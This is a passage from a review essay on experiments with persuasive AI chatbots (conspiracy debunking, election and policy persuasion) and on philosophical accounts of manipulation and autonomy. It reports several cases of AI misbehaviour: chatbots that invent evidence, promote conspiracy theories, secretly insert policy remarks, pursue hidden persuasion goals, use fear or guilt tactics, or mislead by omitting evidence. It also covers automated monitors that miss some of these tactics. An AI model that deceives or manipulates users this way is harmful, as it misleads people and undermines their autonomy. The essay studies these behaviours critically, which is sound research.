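Paid participants also differ from the public. In *Just the Facts*, 56% had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and older. Hackenburg and colleagues found much the same results after weighting their participants to match the British population by age, sex and education. This suggests that demographic differences matter little, but weighting can't show how people would respond if they weren't paid for their attention.

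Most outcomes are ratings rather than actions, and the two don't always change together. AI that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief in them but had little effect on mock social media posts, and the chatbot in the American HPV trial raised parents' intentions but had no detectable effect on vaccinations. The donation experiment is the best evidence that AI can change behaviour, though giving away part of a £1 bonus takes much less effort than getting a child vaccinated.

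### Why some changes last longer than others

The first 2024 debunking experiment found no measurable fading after two months, and the corrected data from Costello and colleagues support the same conclusion. But Rabb and colleagues found that about half of the effect on antisemitic beliefs had gone after five weeks. That is closer to the political results, including Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment, in which about 5 of 13 points remained after five weeks. The 2024 result may therefore be unusually durable, rather than evidence that belief changes generally last longer for conspiracy theories than for politics.

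Some of the difference in the share retained may also come from how it was calculated. Researchers in the first 2024 experiment compared the treatment group's later ratings with its ratings at the end of the conversation. Those in the British experiments compared the treatment and control groups at both times, and those in the candidate experiment used a regression. The candidate effect was also so small initially that a one-point change would alter the share retained by about a third.

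Persuasive effects may fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank to 36% of its size each month, less than 1% would be left after five months (0.36⁵ ≈ 0.006). In the later British experiments, 15% remained after five to ten months. The comparison is rough because these experiments used different models and policies. Still, an immediate rating may combine a passing reaction with a smaller lasting change.

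Changes in belief may last because people remember the evidence. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave might learn that a rod along the top held it out. If she remembers this, she has permanently lost one of her reasons. A preference for a candidate usually rests on many considerations, so remembering a few new facts may make little difference. But the British conversations were also full of facts, and almost two-thirds of their effect disappeared within a month. By then, a conversation had about the same effect as a 200-word message, perhaps because people remembered only a point or two from either.

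Another possibility is that people's doubts about conspiracy theories lasted because nobody argued them out of those doubts. The candidate follow-up took place during the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when participants heard constantly from both sides. Few people probably come across new arguments for an old conspiracy theory in an ordinary two months. This explanation works less well for the British policies. Many were too obscure to attract much campaigning, but the effects on people's views of them faded about as much as the effects in the candidate study.

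Friends and relatives could also persuade people to believe a theory again. In *Just the Facts*, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with the theory most. Costello and colleagues did not survey these participants again, so we don't know whether their friends and relatives later undid the change.

People may also repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. In the first 2024 experiment, they rated the same personal sentence immediately after the conversation, 10 days later and two months later, so some may have remembered roughly where they had put the slider. But the British participants also gave their opinions more than once, and their opinions moved back. Belief in other famous conspiracy theories also remained lower after two months, and few people would remember their ratings for a dozen or more statements.

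To test whether people are just repeating their earlier answers, researchers could randomly skip the rating immediately after the conversation for some participants. If the effect lasted only among people who had given that rating, they were probably repeating it. A week later, the researchers could randomly send people a reminder of the AI's evidence, an argument for the other side, or nothing. The reminder should slow the fading if forgetting causes it, and the opposing argument should speed it up if counterarguments are the cause.

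An ethics board might reasonably refuse to let researchers send people new arguments for a false conspiracy theory. The researchers could limit that part of the experiment to disputed policies and run the rest on both policies and conspiracy theories, with the same measures and follow-up dates. This would also test whether the effects of debunking last longer than those of political persuasion.

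## What the results can show about respect for autonomy

No experiment has directly measured whether an AI respected people's autonomy. Researchers have measured how far beliefs moved, how long the change lasted and how accurate the AI's claims were, but good results on these measures do not by themselves show respect for autonomy.

### How far people moved

Debunking worked poorly without facts, so people who changed their minds a lot were presumably responding to reasons.

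Invented evidence also changed people's beliefs substantially, so a large effect shows at most that they were given something that looked like a reason.

One could still defend the size of a belief change as a measure by comparing it with the change the evidence warrants. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a theory and then learns something that is four times as likely if the theory is false. Her odds fall from 4 to 1 in favour to even, so she should now be 50% sure. A drop to only 64% would be too small, and a drop to 20% would be too large.

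Nobody has worked out such a benchmark for these conversations. Doing so would be hard, because how much a person should change her beliefs depends on what she already knew and how much reason she had to trust the AI. It is easier to compare how much good and bad arguments change people's beliefs, as Jones and colleagues did with right and wrong answers to puzzles, and this comparison shows more about people's reasoning than either effect does alone.

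A small effect on people's beliefs does not show that the AI system respected their autonomy. A campaigner who lies to voters has tried to deceive them, even if nobody believes the lie.

### How long the change lasted

A lasting change in belief may be a sign of understanding, because someone who has understood an argument can reconstruct it after she has forgotten the conversation. But mistaken beliefs, such as Harriet's belief that she is her husband's inferior, can last just as long.

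Even a true belief may have lasted only because nobody has challenged it. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna trying to win Bob over to her view on abortion. She leaves out some facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation because Anna gives sound arguments for a conclusion she sincerely believes, but controls what Bob gets to consider. Even if Anna is right, Bob doesn't know the full case for or against his new belief, and he may abandon it and stop trusting Anna when he comes across the missing facts.

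Researchers would therefore learn more by arguing against a person's new belief and seeing whether she keeps it. Keeping it through every challenge would be a bad sign, since a reasonable person gives up a belief when she hears a good enough objection. Researchers have corrected people whom an AI had misled, but they have not similarly challenged people after an AI debunked their beliefs.

If a change in belief fades, that also does not show that the persuasion was disrespectful. A voter might weigh a good argument about rail fares, change her mind, and forget the argument within a month. Her view may then drift back even though the persuader did nothing wrong.

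### Four kinds of accuracy

Accuracy seems more closely connected to respect, because people who hear true claims at least have sound information to reason from. But "accurate" can describe the AI's claims, its selection of claims, the belief a person ends up with, or how they reached it, and an AI can do well on one of these and badly on another.

In the July version of their paper on experiments in promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues counted an AI's checkable claims about a participant's theory as false if they scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy. When an AI without safeguards argued against the theories, 11.8% of these claims were false, and belief fell by 12.1 points. When an ordinary AI instructed to be accurate argued for the theories, only 5.9% were false, yet belief rose by 4.6 points. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so the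 AI that made fewer false claims was usually the one leading people away from the truth.

Falsehoods may still have caused some of the increase in belief. The AI instructed to be accurate made about 12 claims per conversation, and 5.9% of them were false, or roughly 0.7 per conversation. However, belief also rose in the conversations with the highest accuracy scores, which suggests that selective use of true claims was enough to mislead some people.

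| Case | True claims? | Fair selection? | Truer belief? | Sound route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI free to invent evidence against a conspiracy theory | Mostly | Unknown | Usually | Not where it invented evidence |
| AI promoting a conspiracy theory with accurate claims | Mostly | No | Rarely | No |
| Anna and Bob, if Anna is right | Yes | No | Yes | Incomplete |
| GPT-5.1 choosing examples in the number puzzle | Yes | No | Rarely | No |

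Breakey accepts that every speaker has to select what to say and that demanding a complete account would rule out nearly all argument, and therefore limits the charge of manipulation. The charge doesn't apply when a speaker leaves out a point for lack of time, when the listener already knows the point, or when the listener has good reason to expect one-sided advocacy, as most people do from a salesperson. Nor does it apply to a science teacher who leaves out the case for a flat earth, since nobody expects the teacher to raise it.

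The debunking conversations raise less concern about respect for autonomy, because participants had written out their own evidence before the AI replied and so already had much of what it might have left out. The election chatbots raise more concern. A voter worried about Medicare may not have known about Trump's earlier budget proposals, and she had no reason to expect the AI to leave them out, because the researchers had described it as neutral.

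Those chatbots don't strictly fit Breakey's definition, which requires the persuader to believe the conclusion, because the researchers assigned each one a candidate at random. That hardly makes the omission better, and Breakey allows that arguments outside the definition can be wrong for the same reasons.

### When the persuader hides its aim

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is hidden influence. If they are right, the assistant that secretly inserted remarks about basic income manipulated its users, while the chatbot that openly argued with its users did not. Yet Velez and colleagues found that the open conversation had about ten times the effect, so ranking the two systems by how much they changed people's views would place the manipulative one far lower.

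The account can accept this, because using someone's trust to advance a secret aim is disrespectful even if her views stay the same, just as a burglar who finds nothing worth stealing has still broken in. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser et al., 2019) argues that the deeper harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy, not their finances, and a similar point applies to their opinions. The size of the effect still matters for how much damage the manipulation does, and so for how urgent it is to prevent.

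According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A secret campaign with a tiny effect might therefore fall outside the ban, even if it failed to respect people's autonomy.

In the basic income case, users could read everything the assistant wrote about the policy, and only its purpose was hidden. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including Radim Belohrad, think a hidden purpose is what makes influence manipulative. But nagging and guilt trips are a problem for this view too, because they can seem manipulative even though their purpose is usually obvious. An AI that openly tried to frighten voters would be a similar case. A hidden aim is a good reason to object to persuasion, but persuasion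 with an open aim can still be disrespectful.

Breakey's sunlight test checks whether the persuasion would still work if the person understood and agreed to what the persuader was doing. The debunking conversations seem to pass, since announcing the AI's aim made little difference in *Just the Facts*. The British policy chatbot did less well, because revealing its aim and instructions cut its effect by about half.

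The chatbot's influence fell by half when people knew it was arguing for one side, but that drop doesn't measure how much of the influence was illegitimate. People who learn that someone wants to persuade them may become defensive and dismiss good arguments along with bad ones. The remaining influence was not necessarily legitimate, because people who know that an AI is arguing for one side may still not know which of its claims are false.

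### Persuaders that are indifferent to the truth

Perhaps the problem with a persuasive AI is that the truth makes no difference to what it argues. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk proposes that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. For example, people who share fake news often choose stories to show which group they belong to, rather than for what the stories reveal. Klenk used to call this indifference carelessness, but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan very carefully.

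This view captures what seems wrong with an AI instructed only to persuade. When Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to persuade people of conspiracy theories, it tried to in 97% of conversations, and when they told it to talk people out of them, it tried to in 99%. It followed its instructions almost regardless of which side had the better evidence.

The same reasoning creates a problem for the debunking AI of 2024, which had instructions to lower belief in any theory a participant named, including the few that were true. If persuaders must care whether their conclusion is true, this AI could fail the requirement even though it gave people mostly accurate evidence against mostly false theories.

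That seems too strict. A defence lawyer argues for whichever client she has, but we don't usually accuse her of manipulating the jury if she presents real evidence and openly takes a side. The jury also hears from the prosecution. Caring about the truth of the conclusion isn't enough either, since Anna cares a great deal and still keeps Bob from considering facts he would find relevant.

Klenk's version is more plausible because it concerns whether the other person gets to see reasons. The lawyer can meet that standard while arguing for a client she privately doubts. The debunking AI may meet it too, since it mostly offered evidence that bore on the participant's own reasons. Reward modelling does not meet it, because it selects replies only for their likely effect.

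We can test how an AI's behaviour depends on the evidence, even though we can't easily tell whether it cares about anything. Researchers could give an AI a claim to defend, show it a document proving that one of its usual arguments is false, and see whether it stops using that argument. They could also check whether it volunteers a serious objection that the user would want to know about.

### Whether correcting people justifies the means

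False beliefs can reduce people's autonomy. A parent who wants to protect her child might refuse a safe vaccine because she thinks it contains a tracking device, and her false belief then stops her from doing what she wants. Correcting her can respect her autonomy more than leaving her alone would. If somebody deceived her, correcting her also helps to undo that interference.

This is a strong argument for debunking, and it might even seem to justify some manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may have done the right thing overall, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better, if that was possible.

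In the debunking experiments, the AI seems to have been able to change beliefs without deceiving people. It was about as effective when it used only accurate arguments as when it could lie, and announcing its aim made little difference. Anyone who wants to correct conspiracy theories therefore has little to gain from lying or hiding their purpose. Breakey allows that a rare emergency might justify withholding evidence, but thinks good consequences don't normally excuse overriding someone's judgement.

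An AI assistant can't avoid influencing people when it answers a question about basic income, because any answer has to put some considerations first. A company might say this in its defense, but it doesn't justify choosing the order to win people over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a passenger on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door.

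Another worry is that one system could steer the beliefs of millions of people. Even if it were right about everything, its owner would have a power over public opinion that nobody agreed to, and could start misusing it without users noticing. Breakey has a similar concern about governments, which might start by suppressing false claims, then suppress true ones they consider misleading, and eventually suppress whatever is politically inconvenient.

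Mistakes are also more serious at scale. About 1.2% of people in the second 2024 experiment named something that had really happened, so in a million such conversations the debunking AI would argue against the truth about 12,000 times. A persuader who withholds evidence loses the chance to learn from the people she is persuading. Bob might have shown Anna that the facts she left out mattered, and a system that treats every disagreement as an error to remove would lose the chance to learn from everyone it talks to.

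Newspapers, schools and encyclopaedias also influence millions of people, so scale can't be the whole objection. A chatbot's arguments are much harder to answer because they are private and can differ between users, whereas critics can read an encyclopaedia entry and publish a reply. Competing assistants and outside audits would reduce this problem. Experiments on individual beliefs can't measure it, because a chatbot can treat one person well and still be part of a system that gives its owner too much power.

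### How people judge persuasion by AI

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked people what they thought of political outreach by AI before anyone tried to persuade them. In early 2026, 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons each named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign used a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade.

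The table shows how each feature changed average ratings on seven-point scales. Only one difference in willingness to take part, −0.23, was statistically significant.

| Rating | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK | AI instead of human: US | AI instead of human: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
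| Negative view of the organization | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

People found an attempt to persuade them much more threatening to their freedom than the use of AI, but considered the two about equally unacceptable. When asked whether campaigns should operate this way, they reacted more strongly to the AI than to the persuasion, which suggests that they object to AI largely because they think it is the wrong way to run a campaign. This fits the same researchers' later finding that learning a chatbot's aim made people harder to persuade, while an "AI-generated" label did not.

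A campaign that hasn't asked people for permission can't assume they would have agreed, because acceptability ratings averaged only 3.6 out of 7 in both countries. The results may be less negative for campaigns that people agree with or for issues they care less about. Participants also judged a short description instead of a real conversation.

The ratings are much weaker evidence about whether a particular conversation respects someone's autonomy. People can feel threatened when someone contradicts them on an important issue, even if that person is honest and open. They can also feel comfortable while an AI misleads them, as many did when it promoted conspiracy theories.

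### Scoring the methods separately from the results

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to measure an AI's methods as well as its effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics in some conversations, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the others.

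Another model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% from the other version. But the two versions' effects on people's policy views, and on their willingness to sign a petition or donate, did not differ significantly. In finance and health, the version instructed to manipulate was more effective on some measures of belief.

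Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the AI may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. They are also not corrected for the number of tests.

Scoring the methods is an advance, because an AI that tries to frighten people into agreement has treated them badly whether or not it succeeds. Developers can also run such checks before releasing a model. But the list of tactics doesn't include leaving out important evidence, and even the information cards were one-sided. An AI could therefore get a perfect score while withholding important evidence from every user, as Anna did with Bob.

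Both versions also had a secret goal. If manipulation means hidden influence, the second version was manipulating people throughout, not only in 8.8% of its replies. Any such score depends on what evaluators count as manipulation, so it would help if they reported separate scores for hidden aims, false claims, omissions and pressure.

### A more informative experiment

A better experiment would test whether people respond differently to good and bad arguments, and whether they understand what persuaded them. Researchers could start from the design that Costello and colleagues used, in which unsure people talk with an AI that argues for or against a claim. Instead of letting participants choose conspiracy theories, the researchers could prepare claims that experts can settle but most people are unsure about, such as whether a past policy reduced road deaths. Half would be true and half false.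 The researchers would know which side was right, and temporarily believing a false claim would do participants little harm.

The researchers would then randomly vary three things:

- whether the AI argues for the correct side or the incorrect one;
- whether participants learn beforehand which side it will argue for;
- whether it has to mention the best evidence against its own side.

In every version, the AI would make only accurate claims, so to argue for the incorrect side it would have to rely on selecting which ones to present. A separate group would discuss an unrelated topic.

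A week later, participants would rate the claim again and explain the AI's main reason in their own words. They would also pick from several new facts the one that would most weaken the AI's argument, which is hard to do from memory alone. Everyone would then hear a second AI make the best accurate case for the other side, rate the claim a final time, and learn the correct answer.

| Result | If people weigh the reasons | If they yield to confidence or quantity |
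|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect sides | The correct side persuades more | Both persuade equally |
| Learning the AI's aim | Weakens the incorrect side more | Weakens both equally, or neither |
| Explaining the argument later | People who can explain it keep more of the change | Explaining it makes no difference |
| Hearing the other side | Mistaken beliefs fall more than correct ones | People follow whoever argued last |

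The researchers would check whether disclosure changes the gap between how far the AI moves people when it is right and how far it moves them when it is wrong. Suppose that, without disclosure, the AI moves people by 12 points when it is right and 10 when it is wrong, a gap of 2. If disclosure changes these effects to 9 and 4, the gap grows to 5, and people have become better at telling when the AI is right. If it changes them to 6 and 4, the gap is still 2, and people have only become harder to persuade.

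Researchers would need roughly 5,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting that 3-point growth in the gap, if ratings vary by about 20 points after allowing for people's first answers. They would need more people to cover dropout and the control group. This is feasible, since the British policy experiments had more than 42,000 participants.

A participant who can't explain the AI's argument may still be autonomous, because on Scanlon's view she can rely on a source she has good grounds to trust. The researchers could therefore ask participants why they trusted the AI. They could also give some participants the AI's true record on earlier questions, to see whether they trusted a reliable AI more than an unreliable one. They should collect the one-week rating before asking for any explanation, because trying to explain a belief can change how confident people are in it.
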